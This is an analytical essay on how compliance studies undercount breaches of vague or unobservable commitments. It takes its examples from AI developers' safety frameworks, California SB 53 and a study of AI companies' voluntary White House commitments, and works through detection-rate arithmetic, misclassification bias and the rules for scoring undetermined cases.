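# Why vague commitments look better kept than precise ones: undetected breach in the measurement of compliance

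## What a compliance rate counts and what it misses

A compliance study compares what organisations undertook to do with what they did, and usually reports the result as a percentage. A company that kept 12 of its 16 pledges, for example, scores 75 per cent. Each commitment counted, whether in a treaty, law, pledge or company policy, is called a provision. The published figure is *measured compliance*, the share of provisions that the study scores as kept. Readers tend to take it for *true compliance*, the share actually kept among provisions worded clearly enough to determine whether they were kept. Researchers on business regulation have long worried about the gap between the two. In *Measuring Compliance*, Rorie and van Rooij (2022) call the measurement of compliance and noncompliance a "fundamental challenge", and their volume includes a chapter on interviewing people about undetected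 legal deviance.

A hypothetical AI developer makes two commitments in its policy. The first is "We will publish the safety test report for our new model on our website by 1 March," and the second is "We will apply appropriate safeguards before we release the model." The developer breaks the first by publishing no report, and the second by releasing the model with only a filter that its own engineers know does not work.

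On 2 March, anyone with a browser can record the first breach. The company may have an excuse, but it cannot dispute that the date has passed and the page is missing. To record the other breach, an outsider has to find out which safeguards the company applied, learn how well they work, and show that "appropriate" required more. The engineers gave their opinion of the filter in an internal message channel. Even if those messages leak, the company can reply that the filter was appropriate to the risk as managers understood it at the time. A study of this company would probably record only one of the two breaches, the one of the more clearly worded provision.

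### Safety frameworks

The companies that build the most capable AI models have written many provisions of both sorts into their safety frameworks. A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer says how it will test its models for severe risks, such as help with making biological weapons, and what it will do about the results. Much of the content is conditional, committing the developer to add safeguards or halt if tests show that a model has a certain dangerous capability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, the research organisation that introduced the idea in 2023, lists twelve companies with a published framework, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

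California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) now requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework and comply with it (AGORA's archived copy, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), gave the effective date as 1 January 2026. Developers that break their own frameworks can be fined up to $1 million per violation, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, who add that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation.

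### From conduct to score

A breach affects a published compliance rate only after several steps: the conduct must leave a trace, the trace must reach an outsider, a coder (the researcher who assigns the scores) must judge the conduct against the commitment's wording, and the score must enter an average. The breach can be lost at any of these steps.

A promise to halt development once a model passes a dangerous capability threshold requires nothing until a model passes it, and the developer usually runs the test that determines whether one has. If the test is too weak to find the capability, the developer may break its promise without anyone knowing, including the developer. If no model has passed the threshold, the developer has not broken its promise, but a study that scores the promise as kept is counting a commitment that has not yet required the developer to do anything.

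Many breaches are omissions, which leave little evidence. When a safety team skips a review, nobody records the omission, and outsiders can't distinguish the skipped review from one the company did not publish. Duties to publish are the main exception, because outsiders can see when nothing has been published.

Even where a trace exists, a company may keep it internal or share it only with a government office. Under SB 53, for example, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they specify. These summaries are confidential, and the statute exempts them from the state's public records law, along with reports of critical safety incidents and reports from employees. Developers may also redact the documents they publish where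 trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security require it, but they must describe the redaction as far as those concerns permit and keep the full text for five years. These limits are reasonable, since a complete account of how a company guards its models would help someone steal them, but they mean that a state official could know about a missed quarterly summary that a researcher has no way to detect.

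Third-party audits will provide another source of evidence about compliance. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, an Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires annual audits of compliance with safety frameworks from January 2028. State authorities will get the full reports, and the public will get redacted summaries. Auditors will see far more than researchers limited to public sources, but a tracker that uses those sources will still depend on what the summaries disclose.

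Even with evidence of what a company did, the coder must decide whether the conduct breaks the provision, and a word like "appropriate" may be too vague to settle that. A cautious coder will hesitate to accuse a company of breaking a provision that the company can read differently. The result is often an *undetermined case*, a provision that the coder cannot score as kept or broken because evidence is missing or the wording is too vague.

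To calculate an average, the study needs a rule for cases it could not classify as kept or broken. It can drop them, count them as kept, count them as broken or count them as half kept. If it drops them, any real breaches among them disappear from the rate, just as undetected breaches do.

A breach's *detection probability* is the chance that it passes all these steps and becomes a *recorded breach*. The chances at the successive steps multiply, so a very low chance at any one step keeps nearly every breach out of the record. There is no reason to expect the same detection probability for every provision. Where it differs, measured compliance differs too, even between provisions that developers break equally often. This error is the *observability bias*, and its size depends on how often developers break each kind of provision and how many of those breaches are recorded.

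### Hidden conduct and wording without a verdict

The phrase "unobservable breach" covers two different problems. A company may promise to keep its model on encrypted servers and fail to do so, and the breach goes unnoticed because no outsider inspects the servers, even though the promise is clear. Or a company may release a model with a full and honest list of its safeguards, and informed readers may still disagree on whether the list is "appropriate" because the word is too vague to settle the question.

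Work on vagueness in law offers a way to tell these apart. In *Has Vagueness Really No Function in Law?*, the philosopher David Lanius calls an expression vague if it allows borderline cases, in which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. Following another philosopher, Roy Sorensen, he distinguishes relative borderline cases, which some further means of inquiry would settle, from absolute ones, which no inquiry could. Lanius imagines a judge who sorts documents into relevant, irrelevant and unclear piles. With more work she can move some documents out of the unclear pile. Those that remain after she has exhausted every means of finding out are absolute borderline cases, and only such cases make an expression vague.

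To tell whether hidden conduct or vague wording makes compliance hard to score, researchers can imagine giving the coder every email and log and full access to the servers. If the score would then be obvious, the obstacle was hidden conduct. If the coder still could not decide, the obstacle is the wording, and no audit will remove it.

Lanius also distinguishes vagueness from generality, which people often confuse with it. A general expression covers a wide variety of cases, and it can do so precisely. "We will test every model we train" is a very general promise, but it leaves little doubt about which models it covers.

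Precision is a matter of degree. Lanius notes that almost any vague expression has indefinitely many conceivable borderline cases, and that expressions differ in how many they produce in practice. Even the invented duty to publish a report by 1 March has a few, such as a company that publishes the report with half the pages blacked out. Vague provisions can also have clear breaches. A developer that applies no safeguards to a dangerous model, for example, has not applied appropriate ones. A *precise provision* is therefore best understood as one whose wording settles, for nearly all conduct, whether the conduct keeps or breaks it, and a *vague provision* as one that leaves this unclear for much conduct.

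Wording and *observability*, meaning how far people outside the organisation can see the conduct that a provision governs, can therefore combine in four ways:

| | Conduct visible from outside | Conduct hidden from outside |
|---|---|---|
| **Precise wording** | "We will publish any changed version of this framework within 30 days." | "We will write an internal report on our capability tests at least every six months." |
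| **Vague wording** | "We will publish our test results for major deployments." | "We will review how our safeguards perform on a reasonable cadence." |

These sentences are adapted from real ones. The 30-day rule follows SB 53, although the word "material" before "modifications" makes the statute somewhat vaguer than the version here. The other three follow wordings that Stelling and colleagues quote from the frameworks of G42 (an AI company from the United Arab Emirates), OpenAI and Anthropic (the May 2025 version).

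An archive of old web pages is enough to catch a breach of the 30-day rule. Compliance with the six-monthly internal report is just as easy to judge, but only from inside; a single employee with access to the files could do it. When a developer releases a model without test results, everyone can see that, but the developer can answer that the release was not a major one. To show a breach of the promise of a "reasonable cadence", an outsider would have to learn when the reviews took place and then argue that the interval was unreasonable, so these breaches are presumably the least likely to be detected. An audit would let the auditor see hidden conduct, but only a redraft or an agreed interpretation would give "reasonable" a definite meaning.

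Safety frameworks can be more precise about hidden conduct than about visible conduct. Stelling and colleagues found that developers specify the security measures that protect their models from theft more precisely than the safeguards against misuse of released models. A company that combined the best provisions of all twelve frameworks would score 74 per cent on security measures and 40 per cent on misuse safeguards. Yet outsiders cannot inspect a developer's security, whereas any user can try to get a released model to misbehave. A study that simply compared compliance rates for precise and vague provisions could therefore mistake an effect of visibility for an effect of wording, or miss an effect of wording that visibility had cancelled out.

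### Vague wording and discretionary wording

Vagueness is also easy to confuse with discretion. "We will apply appropriate safeguards" is vague, but it sets a standard that does not depend on the developer's opinion of its own work, so an outsider could in principle show that the developer had missed it. "We will apply the safeguards that our leadership considers appropriate" is a *discretionary provision*, meaning that what is required depends on the developer's own judgement. To show a breach of it, an outsider would have to prove that the leadership never reached a judgement or that staff ignored it. Whether either happened is a fairly precise question, but the conduct involved is almost always hidden.

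xAI's framework, as METR quotes it, describes procedures that the company "may utilize" to manage risk. Because of the word "may", xAI could use none of these procedures and still comply with the sentence as written.

Lanius argues that vagueness has a proper use in law, because lawmakers can leave hard cases to judges and other authorities who will know more about them when they arise. The argument applies poorly to safety frameworks, because a court is separate from the parties whose case it decides, while a developer usually makes the decisions that its own framework leaves open.

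Stelling and colleagues compared how two versions of Google DeepMind's framework handle the upkeep of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The older version stated that the developer "will" update a safety case through adversarial testing and revised threat models, while the newer one says the developer "may" do so if monitoring after release makes it seem necessary. A developer that left a safety case untouched might have breached the older version but could hardly breach the newer one. Measured compliance can therefore rise because a weaker provision makes breaches rarer, as it does here, and not only because breaches become harder to detect.

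### Scoring the text and scoring the conduct

Stelling and colleagues scored what developers' frameworks promise, not whether developers keep those promises. They derived 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and marked twelve frameworks on each criterion from 0 to 100 per cent. Overall scores ran from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. The team assessed only the frameworks, excluding research papers and the documents that developers publish with individual models. They disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, contributed to the G42 framework, which came third, and they publish the reasoning behind every mark.

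Those marks are not compliance rates, and Stelling and colleagues do not present them that way. A developer may do more in private than its framework promises, or may publish detailed promises and fail to carry them out. The researchers write that outsiders cannot tell these cases apart without independent audits.

The two kinds of score can move in opposite directions. Stelling and colleagues give firm commitments more credit than discretionary ones, so vague or permissive drafting lowers a developer's score. In February 2025, xAI's framework committed the company to notify law enforcement immediately in certain circumstances. By August the company had changed this to "may notify", and its score for escalation procedures fell. The same edit would favour the company in a study of adherence, because a failure to notify would no longer count as a breach.

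Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe external assessments of compliance with safety frameworks as limited so far, partly because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce and no standardised external audits exist. The first problem will pass with time, and audits could supply much of the missing information, but a coder who has all the facts will still have to decide what "reasonable" means.

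There is some evidence on how well companies kept older, looser pledges. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes a study that found AI companies' compliance with earlier voluntary commitments was uneven. It was best on measures that show where content came from, such as watermarks, and worst on the security of model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Outsiders are far more likely to see signs of a watermark than to see how a company guards its files. The companies may have neglected security, or they may have done work that researchers had no way to credit, and the ranking alone does not show which. Any study that requires public proof before it scores a commitment as kept would be expected to rate hidden conduct lower, as happened here.

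## The arithmetic of inflated compliance

The gap between measured and true compliance depends on the detection probability, $d$, the breach rate, $b$, and the false alarm rate, $f$. The breach rate is the share of provisions that developers broke. The false alarm rate is the chance that a study records a kept provision as broken.

Suppose a study scores every provision as either kept or broken. On average it correctly records a share $bd$ of the provisions as broken, and wrongly records a further share $(1-b)f$. It counts the rest as kept, so measured compliance, $M$, is

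$$M = 1 - bd - (1-b)f$$

True compliance is $1-b$. Subtracting it from $M$ gives the inflation:

$$M - (1-b) = b(1-d) - (1-b)f$$

The first term is the share of provisions whose breach the study missed, which raises the published compliance rate. The second is the share wrongly recorded as breached, which lowers it.

Epidemiologists use the same equation for imperfect medical tests. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, write the observed rate of a disease as the share of people who are sick and test positive plus the share who are healthy but test positive. Here the disease is a breach and the test is a compliance study.

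The detection probability is the product of the chances at each step:

$$d = t \times r \times c$$

Here $t$ is the share of breaches that leave a trace, $r$ is the share of those traces that reach an outsider, and $c$ is the share of breaches with traces that reach an outsider that the coder classifies as breaches. Vague wording lowers $c$ directly. It may also lower $t$, since a company with no definite duty has less reason to keep records of its compliance.

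The value of $d$ also depends on how often a duty recurs. If a developer skips four quarterly reviews, and each omission has an independent 25 per cent chance of being recorded, the chance that at least one is recorded is 68 per cent.

### When the ranking reverses

Assume for now that the study raises no false alarms, so $f = 0$ and measured compliance is simply $1 - bd$. Write $b_v$ and $d_v$ for vague provisions and $b_p$ and $d_p$ for precise ones. Vague provisions look better kept whenever the study records fewer breaches of them, that is, when $b_v d_v < b_p d_p$. Dividing both sides by $b_v d_p$ gives

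$$\frac{d_v}{d_p} < \frac{b_p}{b_v}$$

If developers break vague provisions twice as often as precise ones, the right-hand side is one half, so the vague provisions will look better kept if their breaches are less than half as likely to be recorded as breaches of the precise ones. If developers break both kinds equally often, the right-hand side is 1, and the vague provisions will look better kept if their breaches are even slightly less likely to be recorded.

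In an invented example, a study covers 100 precise provisions and 100 vague ones. Developers broke 20 of the precise provisions, and the study records 90 per cent of those breaches. They broke 40 of the vague provisions, and the study records 25 per cent of those.

| | Precise | Vague |
|---|---|---|
| Provisions | 100 | 100 |
| Actual breaches | 20 | 40 |
| Recorded breaches | 18 | 10 |
| Measured compliance | 82% | 90% |
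| True compliance | 80% | 60% |
| Inflation (percentage points) | 2 | 30 |

The vague provisions are 8 points ahead in measured compliance but 20 points behind in actual compliance. The detection ratio is 0.25/0.90, or about 0.28, well below the threshold of 0.5. The two groups would have the same measured compliance if the study recorded 45 per cent of the breaches of vague provisions. If it still recorded only 25 per cent, developers would have to break 72 of the 100 vague provisions before their measured compliance fell to 82 per cent, the rate for the precise ones.

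Only the ratio of the two detection probabilities affects which type of provision appears better kept, so the overall quality of the evidence does not determine the order. If both probabilities were halved, a study would report compliance of 91 per cent for precise provisions and 95 per cent for vague ones. The gap would be narrower, but vague provisions would still wrongly appear better kept.

The effect of an audit on this result depends on the step at which breaches are lost. The 25 per cent detection rate could arise because all the conduct is public but coders classify only a quarter of the breaches as breaches. Giving an auditor access to company files would then not change the result. The rate could also arise because 80 per cent of breaches leave a trace, 62.5 per cent of the traces reach an outsider, and coders classify half of the breaches they see as breaches. In that case, an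 audit that exposed every breach would double detection to 50 per cent and lower the measured compliance of vague provisions from 90 to 80 per cent. That is just below the 82 per cent for precise provisions, so the ranking would be right, but the gap would still be far too small.

### When the bias vanishes or changes sign

Measured compliance equals true compliance when detection is perfect and there are no false alarms. The two are also equal when missed breaches and false alarms cancel out, which happens when $b(1-d) = (1-b)f$. The next table keeps the invented vague provisions, with true compliance of 60 per cent, and changes only the two error rates.

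| Detection probability ($d$) | False alarm rate ($f$) | Measured compliance | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0% | 90% | +30 |
| 90% | 0% | 64% | +4 |
| 100% | 0% | 60% | 0 |
| 25% | 20% | 78% | +18 |
| 25% | 50% | 60% | 0 |
| 90% | 20% | 52% | −8 |

In the fifth row, the study misses 30 breaches and records 30 kept provisions as broken, so the rate it reports is exactly right even though 60 of its 100 scores are wrong.

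False alarms are a real possibility in this field. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies only on information that they had released themselves. The paper accepts that a company could satisfy a commitment without publishing evidence of it, and that some companies may lack the authority to disclose what they have shared with governments. It defends the method on the grounds that the commitments were high-profile and the companies had spoken in favour of transparency. Even so, any company that lost marks for a promise it kept in private adds to $f$.

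Investigators with full access also make both errors. In *Measuring White Collar Crime*, Long (1980) used US tax authority audits to estimate how many taxpayers break the law. Long warned that audits miss some violations and that an "enforcement bias" may lead auditors to make claims that would fail in court.

The same error rates can inflate measured compliance for one set of commitments and deflate it for another. When breaches are rare, a study has few to miss and many kept provisions that it could wrongly count as breached. Edwards and colleagues describe a similar problem in medical testing. Of 225 pregnant women who took a rapid HIV test in East Africa, 12 tested positive, or 5.3 per cent. The test detected about 94 per cent of infections and correctly cleared about 97 per cent of uninfected people, but because infection was uncommon, false positives outnumbered missed cases. Correcting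 for these errors lowered the estimate to 2.4 per cent, with a wide margin of error. Similarly, if nearly all commitments are kept, a false alarm rate of only a few per cent could cause a study to understate compliance.

The comparison between vague and precise provisions depends on the difference between their inflation figures. In the original example that difference is 28 points, so vague provisions that are truly 20 points behind appear 8 points ahead. If false alarms affect only the vague provisions, a rate of just over 13 per cent restores the correct order. A study's rule for missing evidence can shift $d$ and $f$ together, since a coder who counts missing evidence as a breach will catch more real breaches and raise more false alarms.

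If $d$ equals $f$, the study carries no information about $b$. A coder who marks one fifth of the broken provisions and one fifth of the kept ones as broken will report 80 per cent compliance, however many provisions the developers broke. If $d$ is less than $f$, measured compliance rises as true compliance falls.

### Why more provisions do not help

A larger study reduces sampling error but not observability bias. In the example, with 100 provisions of each kind, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the vague provisions' lead runs from about −2 to 18 points, so a careful researcher would report no clear difference. With 10,000 provisions of each kind and the same detection probabilities, the interval runs from about 7 to 9 points, and the researcher would report the lead with great confidence, even though the vague provisions' true compliance rate is 20 points lower.

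*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) shows this problem in vaccination surveys with more than 10,000 respondents each. One of them, run through Facebook, had confidence intervals so narrow that they had essentially no chance of containing the true rate. The error came from who answered the survey, whereas in a compliance study it comes from which breaches are recorded. Collecting more of the same data doesn't remove either error.

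When compliance percentages are biased, the ranking based on them may be unreliable too. In the vaccine surveys, the Facebook survey's ranking of US states in March 2021 had a correlation of only 0.31 with the ranking from official figures, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. A roughly equal bias would preserve the ranking, but there is little reason to expect equal bias across provisions that differ in how easily outsiders can judge them.

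### Precision as a variable in a regression

Researchers who suspect that vague and precise provisions differ in other ways, such as subject or company size, would normally use regression, which estimates the effect of one characteristic while holding others constant. In the simplest linear regression, where precision is the only explanatory variable, the estimated effect of precision is the difference between the two measured compliance rates. In the invented example, this estimate is −8 percentage points, while the true effect is +20.

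Hausman (2001), in *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis*, explains that in ordinary linear regression, errors in the outcome add nothing but noise when they are unrelated to the true values. Errors in a yes-or-no outcome always depend on the true value, because a broken provision can only be misrecorded as kept, and a kept one only as broken.

If the error rates are the same for every provision, the errors shrink the estimated effect of precision but don't reverse its sign, as long as $d$ is greater than $f$. Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton (1998), in *Misclassification of the dependent variable in a discrete-response setting*, showed that each characteristic's effect on the recorded outcome is then its true effect multiplied by one minus the sum of the two error rates, which is $d - f$ in the notation used here. If a study recorded half the breaches of both kinds of provision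 and raised no false alarms, measured compliance would be 90 per cent for precise provisions and 80 per cent for vague ones. The estimated effect of precision would be +10 points, half its true size.

Hausman and colleagues applied their method to survey data on whether people had changed jobs. They estimated that the survey wrongly recorded a change for 6 per cent of those who had stayed and missed the change for 31 per cent of those who had moved. On those figures the multiplier is 0.63, so more than a third of any true effect would disappear from the recorded data. According to Hausman, simulations in the 1998 paper also produced substantial bias in probit and logit, the standard models for yes-or-no outcomes, with misclassification of as little as 2 per cent, even in large samples.

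The guarantee about the sign disappears once the error rate depends on the characteristic under study. Meyer and Mittag (2014), in *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models*, derived the bias for this case. In a linear model it depends on how the wrongly positive cases differ from the wrongly negative ones, and it can outweigh the true effect. With no false alarms, the estimated effect of precision splits into two parts:

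$$M_p - M_v = d_p(b_v - b_p) - b_v(d_p - d_v)$$

The first part is the true effect, shrunk by imperfect detection, which in the example is $0.9 \times 0.2$, or 18 points. The second part is the gap in detection multiplied by the breach rate of vague provisions, $0.4 \times 0.65$, or 26 points. Subtracting the second part from the first gives −8 points. If developers broke both kinds of provision at the same rate, the first part would be zero and the regression would still produce a negative effect of precision. If breaches of vague provisions were easier to detect, the second part would add to the first and exaggerate the benefit of precise wording.

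Meyer and Mittag (2017), in the journal version of the same paper, report that their formulas imply shrinkage in most situations, so a reversed sign is not the normal result of misclassification. Compliance researchers still have particular reason to worry, because the wording whose effect they want to measure also affects the coder's ability to recognise a breach. Controlling for company or subject would not remove that link.

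A correction that assumes uniform errors would not remove the bias and could make it worse. Suppose a researcher guesses that the study in the example recorded half of all breaches, and therefore doubles the recorded breaches in both groups. Estimated compliance becomes 64 per cent for precise provisions and 80 per cent for vague ones, so the false lead of vague provisions grows from 8 points to 16. Meyer and Mittag found a similar problem in survey data when they linked answers about food stamps, a US welfare benefit, to administrative records. Estimators that assumed uniform errors made the bias worse in every case they examined where the assumption was false. A usable correction needs a separate detection probability for each kind of provision.

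The standard checks on coding quality, accuracy and agreement between coders, can miss this problem. In the invented example, accuracy is 84 per cent, because 168 of the 200 scores are correct. Two coders using the same public evidence and standard would miss the same 32 breaches and agree perfectly. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), which covers both human and AI coding, warns that annotation errors can bias results even when accuracy and agreement are high. In simulations for *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023), the bias in the uncorrected estimate switched from negative to positive as errors in the outcome became more systematic.

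### Studies that share an error

Agreement between studies is also weaker evidence than it looks if they rely on the same records. In *Measuring Deterrence*, Long (1980) examined research on whether punishment reduces crime, using computer simulations, a reanalysis of earlier studies and new data on federal income tax violations. Estimates of the deterrent effect were quite sensitive to moderate errors in measuring offences or penalties, and such errors also made the findings of different studies more consistent with one another. These findings concern deterrence research as a whole, not just research on tax violations.

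Two hypothetical cities each have 1,000 burglaries and 100 convictions a year, so a burglar is equally likely to be punished in either. The police record 500 burglaries in the first city and 800 in the second. A researcher who divides convictions by recorded burglaries finds a 20 per cent chance of punishment in the first city and 12.5 per cent in the second. The city that seems to punish more also seems to have less crime, although the two have the same amount of both. Other researchers who use police records in the same way will find the same pattern and appear to have replicated the result.

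Compliance studies that all draw on company websites and news reports would miss the same kinds of breach. If each found that vague commitments were better kept than precise ones, the later studies would add little support to the first. A study that used different evidence, such as confidential interviews or full audit reports, would be a more useful test.

In Long's tax data, the association between income and violations across US states was the reverse of the one among individual taxpayers. So a finding that companies with vaguer frameworks have higher compliance rates would not show that the vaguer provisions within a framework are better kept.

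### Provisions without a verdict

The formula assumes that every provision has a true score, which a study can get right or wrong. If the wording doesn't settle whether the conduct complied, there is no true score, so $b$ is undefined for that case, and so is $d$, because there is no breach to detect. This problem doesn't arise in the invented example, which assumes that all 100 vague provisions have a definite answer.

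Suppose instead that only 70 of the provisions have a true answer about whether developers complied, and that developers broke 28 of those. The breach rate is still 40 per cent and true compliance is still 60 per cent, but both figures now describe 70 provisions. How the other 30 affect the published rate depends on the study's rule for undetermined cases, but the result for those 30 cannot be too high or too low, because they have no true rate.

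Researchers cannot always tell these cases from clear breaches that a coder missed, and only the missed breaches lower $c$. Counting provisions without a verdict as undetected breaches overstates both how often developers break vague commitments and how much measured compliance is inflated.

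## How studies score undetermined cases

Each study has a *coding rule* for undetermined cases, which may count them as kept, count them as broken, drop them, give them partial credit or report them separately. The choice of rule can change the headline percentage by tens of points, but readers cannot tell from the percentage alone which rule the study used.

Some projects treat a lack of reported problems as a good result. The Societal Violence Scale rates violence in different countries, using the US State Department's human rights reports. *Coding SVS*, the Political Terror Scale's instructions for coders, starts every score at 1 and allows a change only if a report contains evidence of a problem. It tells coders to remember that they are "coding the reports, not the country". A country whose violence nobody reported therefore scores as well as a peaceful one. A tracker that lists only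 breaches has the same effect if readers assume that companies kept all their other commitments.

Other projects record missing information separately. The HIV Policy Lab's *Codebook* has categories for policies that a country has adopted, partially adopted or not adopted, and another for policies on which data is not available. If undetermined cases get half credit instead, a reader who sees 0.5 in a table of scores cannot tell whether the coder found that the country had adopted part of the policy or could not determine whether it had adopted the policy.

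### Ten provisions under four rules

In a hypothetical study, a coder scores a company's compliance with ten vague provisions and ten precise ones. The coder finds that the company kept 3 of the vague provisions and broke 1, and leaves the other 6 undetermined. Of the precise provisions, the coder finds that the company kept 6 and broke 3, and leaves 1 undetermined.

| Rule for undetermined cases | Vague provisions | Precise provisions | Which look better kept |
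|---|---|---|---|
| Count as kept | 90% | 70% | Vague, by 20 points |
| Drop | 75% | 67% | Vague, by 8 points |
| Give half credit | 60% | 65% | Precise, by 5 points |
| Count as broken | 30% | 60% | Precise, by 30 points |

The evidence is the same in every row, but a newspaper could report that the company keeps its vague promises far better or far worse than its precise ones, depending on the study's method for scoring undetermined cases.

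Apart from dropping, these rules differ only in how much credit they give an undetermined case. Let $K$ be the number of provisions scored as kept, $U$ the number undetermined, $N$ the total, and $w$ the credit for each undetermined case, from 0 for broken to 1 for kept. The published rate is then

$$M = \frac{K + wU}{N}$$

Each extra tenth of credit adds 6 points to the rate for vague provisions and 1 point to the rate for precise ones. If $w$ is the credit given to each undetermined case, the two rates are equal when $3 + 6w = 6 + w$, or $w = 0.6$. Above that, the vague provisions look better kept. A generous rule always raises the rate more for the group with more undetermined cases, and vague wording produces such cases.

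Dropping the undetermined cases spares the coder from guessing, but it implicitly gives them the same rate as the cases the coder could score, a credit of 0.75 for the vague provisions and 0.67 for the precise one. That would be right if companies kept undetermined provisions about as often as the others, but they may not have. Companies have more reason to publish evidence when they have kept a promise than when they have broken it, so the undetermined cases may contain more than their share of breaches. Companies also stay silent for innocent reasons, such as security, so the undetermined cases could instead contain less than their share.

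Suppose an audit later finds that the company kept 3 of the 6 undetermined vague provisions and broke the other 3, so that true compliance is 60 per cent. A coder who had counted the undetermined cases as kept would have detected 1 of the 4 breaches, a detection probability of 25 per cent, with no false alarms. A coder who had counted them as broken would have detected all 4 breaches but marked 3 of the 6 kept provisions as broken, a false alarm rate of 50 per cent. The published compliance rates would be 90 per cent and 30 per cent, the first 30 points too high and the second 30 points too low. Half credit would give the correct figure, but only because the company happened to keep half of the undetermined provisions.

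### Worst-case bounds

A researcher who doesn't want to choose a rule can publish both the lowest possible rate, which counts every undetermined case as broken, and the highest, which counts every one as kept. These worst-case bounds are 30 and 90 per cent for the vague provisions and 60 and 70 per cent for the precise ones. The gap between the bounds equals the share of cases that are undetermined, which is 60 per cent for the vague provisions and 10 per cent for the precise ones.

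Here the range for the precise provisions lies entirely inside the range for the vague ones. The vague provisions could be 30 points ahead (90 against 60) or 40 points behind (30 against 70), and the evidence cannot show which. A study that published only one row of the table would report a ranking its data do not support.

The bounds hold regardless of why a case is undetermined or how often companies keep such provisions. They also hold when some cases have no answer. If the wording is too vague to settle 4 of the 6 undetermined vague provisions, and the other 2 concern hidden conduct, then true compliance is a rate for only the 6 provisions that have an answer. The company kept between 3 and 5 of those, or 50 to 83 per cent, which is inside the original range. The true rate also stays inside that range for any other split of the six undetermined provisions.

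The bounds account for the cases that a coder marks as undetermined, but they assume that the coder scored the rest correctly. If the company secretly broke one of the 3 vague provisions that the coder marked as kept, the lowest possible rate is 20 per cent, not 30. A larger study does not narrow the bounds if the same share of provisions remains undetermined.

Extra assumptions narrow the ranges. A researcher might assume that companies keep undetermined provisions no more often than those the coder could score, on the grounds that companies like to advertise their successes. The rate from the dropping rule then becomes the upper bound, and the ranges shrink to 30–75 per cent for the vague provisions and 60–67 per cent for the precise ones. These ranges still overlap, and a critic who thinks that companies often keep quiet about good security would reject the assumption.

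### Sixteen AI companies and the White House

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang and three co-authors, is the most detailed compliance study of AI companies so far. It treats missing evidence as failure. Fifteen companies made the eight commitments in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments range from testing models for dangerous capabilities to supporting research on "society's greatest challenges".

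Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. With 16 companies, that made 480 scores. For evidence, they used company documents published up to the end of 2024, including technical reports, blog posts and usage policies. They found these by hand and with a search script that queried a language model. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, partly out of fairness, since companies then control their own scores by deciding what to publish.

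A score of 1 means that the search found company documents sufficient to show that the company had met the indicator. A score of 0 means that the search found inadequate documents or none. A 0 can therefore mean a broken promise, a promise kept in private, or wording that the scorers could not match to the company's account. Salesforce, for example, had run 19 internal red-teaming exercises, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It scored 0 because nothing showed that the exercises covered misuse, societal risks and national security.

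The rule can also hide breaches. A company earns the point by describing its own conduct, and the scorers ignored press reports and leaks, so a journalist who exposed the description as false would not have changed the score.

Two of the authors scored every case independently and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6 per cent. All four then discussed the other 117 and agreed a final score for each. Wang and colleagues call the initial result substantial agreement, which seems generous, because two people who each awarded points at random to about half of the cases would agree about half the time. They name the ambiguity of the commitments as a core source of the disagreement, along with differences in how much detail the companies had published. If they had reported the disputed cases as undetermined instead of settling them, the worst-case bounds on the overall rate would be 24 percentage points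 apart.

#### Model-weight security

Companies did worst on the security of model weights. The commitment has three indicators: storing the weights in a secure environment, running a programme to detect insider threats, and limiting access to staff who need it. Most companies scored zero. Google received one point of three because the scorers found a statement about access controls but no information on how it protected the weights of its Gemini models. IBM and Nvidia sell security services to clients, but both scored zero because they did not clearly disclose that they used the same practices on their own models.

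Wang and colleagues acknowledge that full transparency about security could weaken it. They argue that because at least one company met each of the three indicators, the others could probably disclose more without harm. This is a fair criticism of the companies' transparency, but it is not evidence that their security was poor.

The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17 per cent in the abstract and 22.9 per cent in the text, because Palantir is scored in two ways. The text lists Palantir among eleven companies with a score of zero and states that no company received full marks. With Palantir at zero, the companies' scores total 8 points out of a possible 48, or 16.7 per cent, which matches the abstract. In the released scores, however, Palantir has all three points, which the scorers gave by default because, to their knowledge, it did not develop frontier models. That brings the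 total to 11 out of 48, or 22.9 per cent. Excluding Palantir would give 8 out of 45, or 17.8 per cent.

Palantir's overall score differs in the same way, at 36.7 per cent in the text and 46.7 per cent in the released scores. The average for all companies is 52 per cent in the abstract on the conference proceedings' website and 54 per cent in the abstract of the published paper. The text gives 53.3 per cent, which matches the released scores. None of these differences changes the paper's argument, but the rule for scoring a single company, which the commitment may not have covered, moved the average for a commitment with only three indicators by 6 points.

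#### Watermarks for companies without images

The commitment on provenance, which covers watermarks and other signs of where audio and visual content came from, had the highest average score, 92.2 per cent. Eight of the 16 companies had no model that produced audio or visual content, and the scorers gave each of them all four points by default. The other eight, including Apple, which got no points, averaged 83.9 per cent according to the text, or 84.4 per cent (27 points out of 32) in the released scores.

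When the scorers could not test a provision, they counted it as broken if the company had published no evidence and as kept if the company had no relevant product. Neither choice is absurd, and Wang and colleagues are open about both, but the defaults for provenance and for Palantir's weights account for 35 of the 256 points awarded. Without them, the overall average falls from 53.3 to 49.7 per cent.

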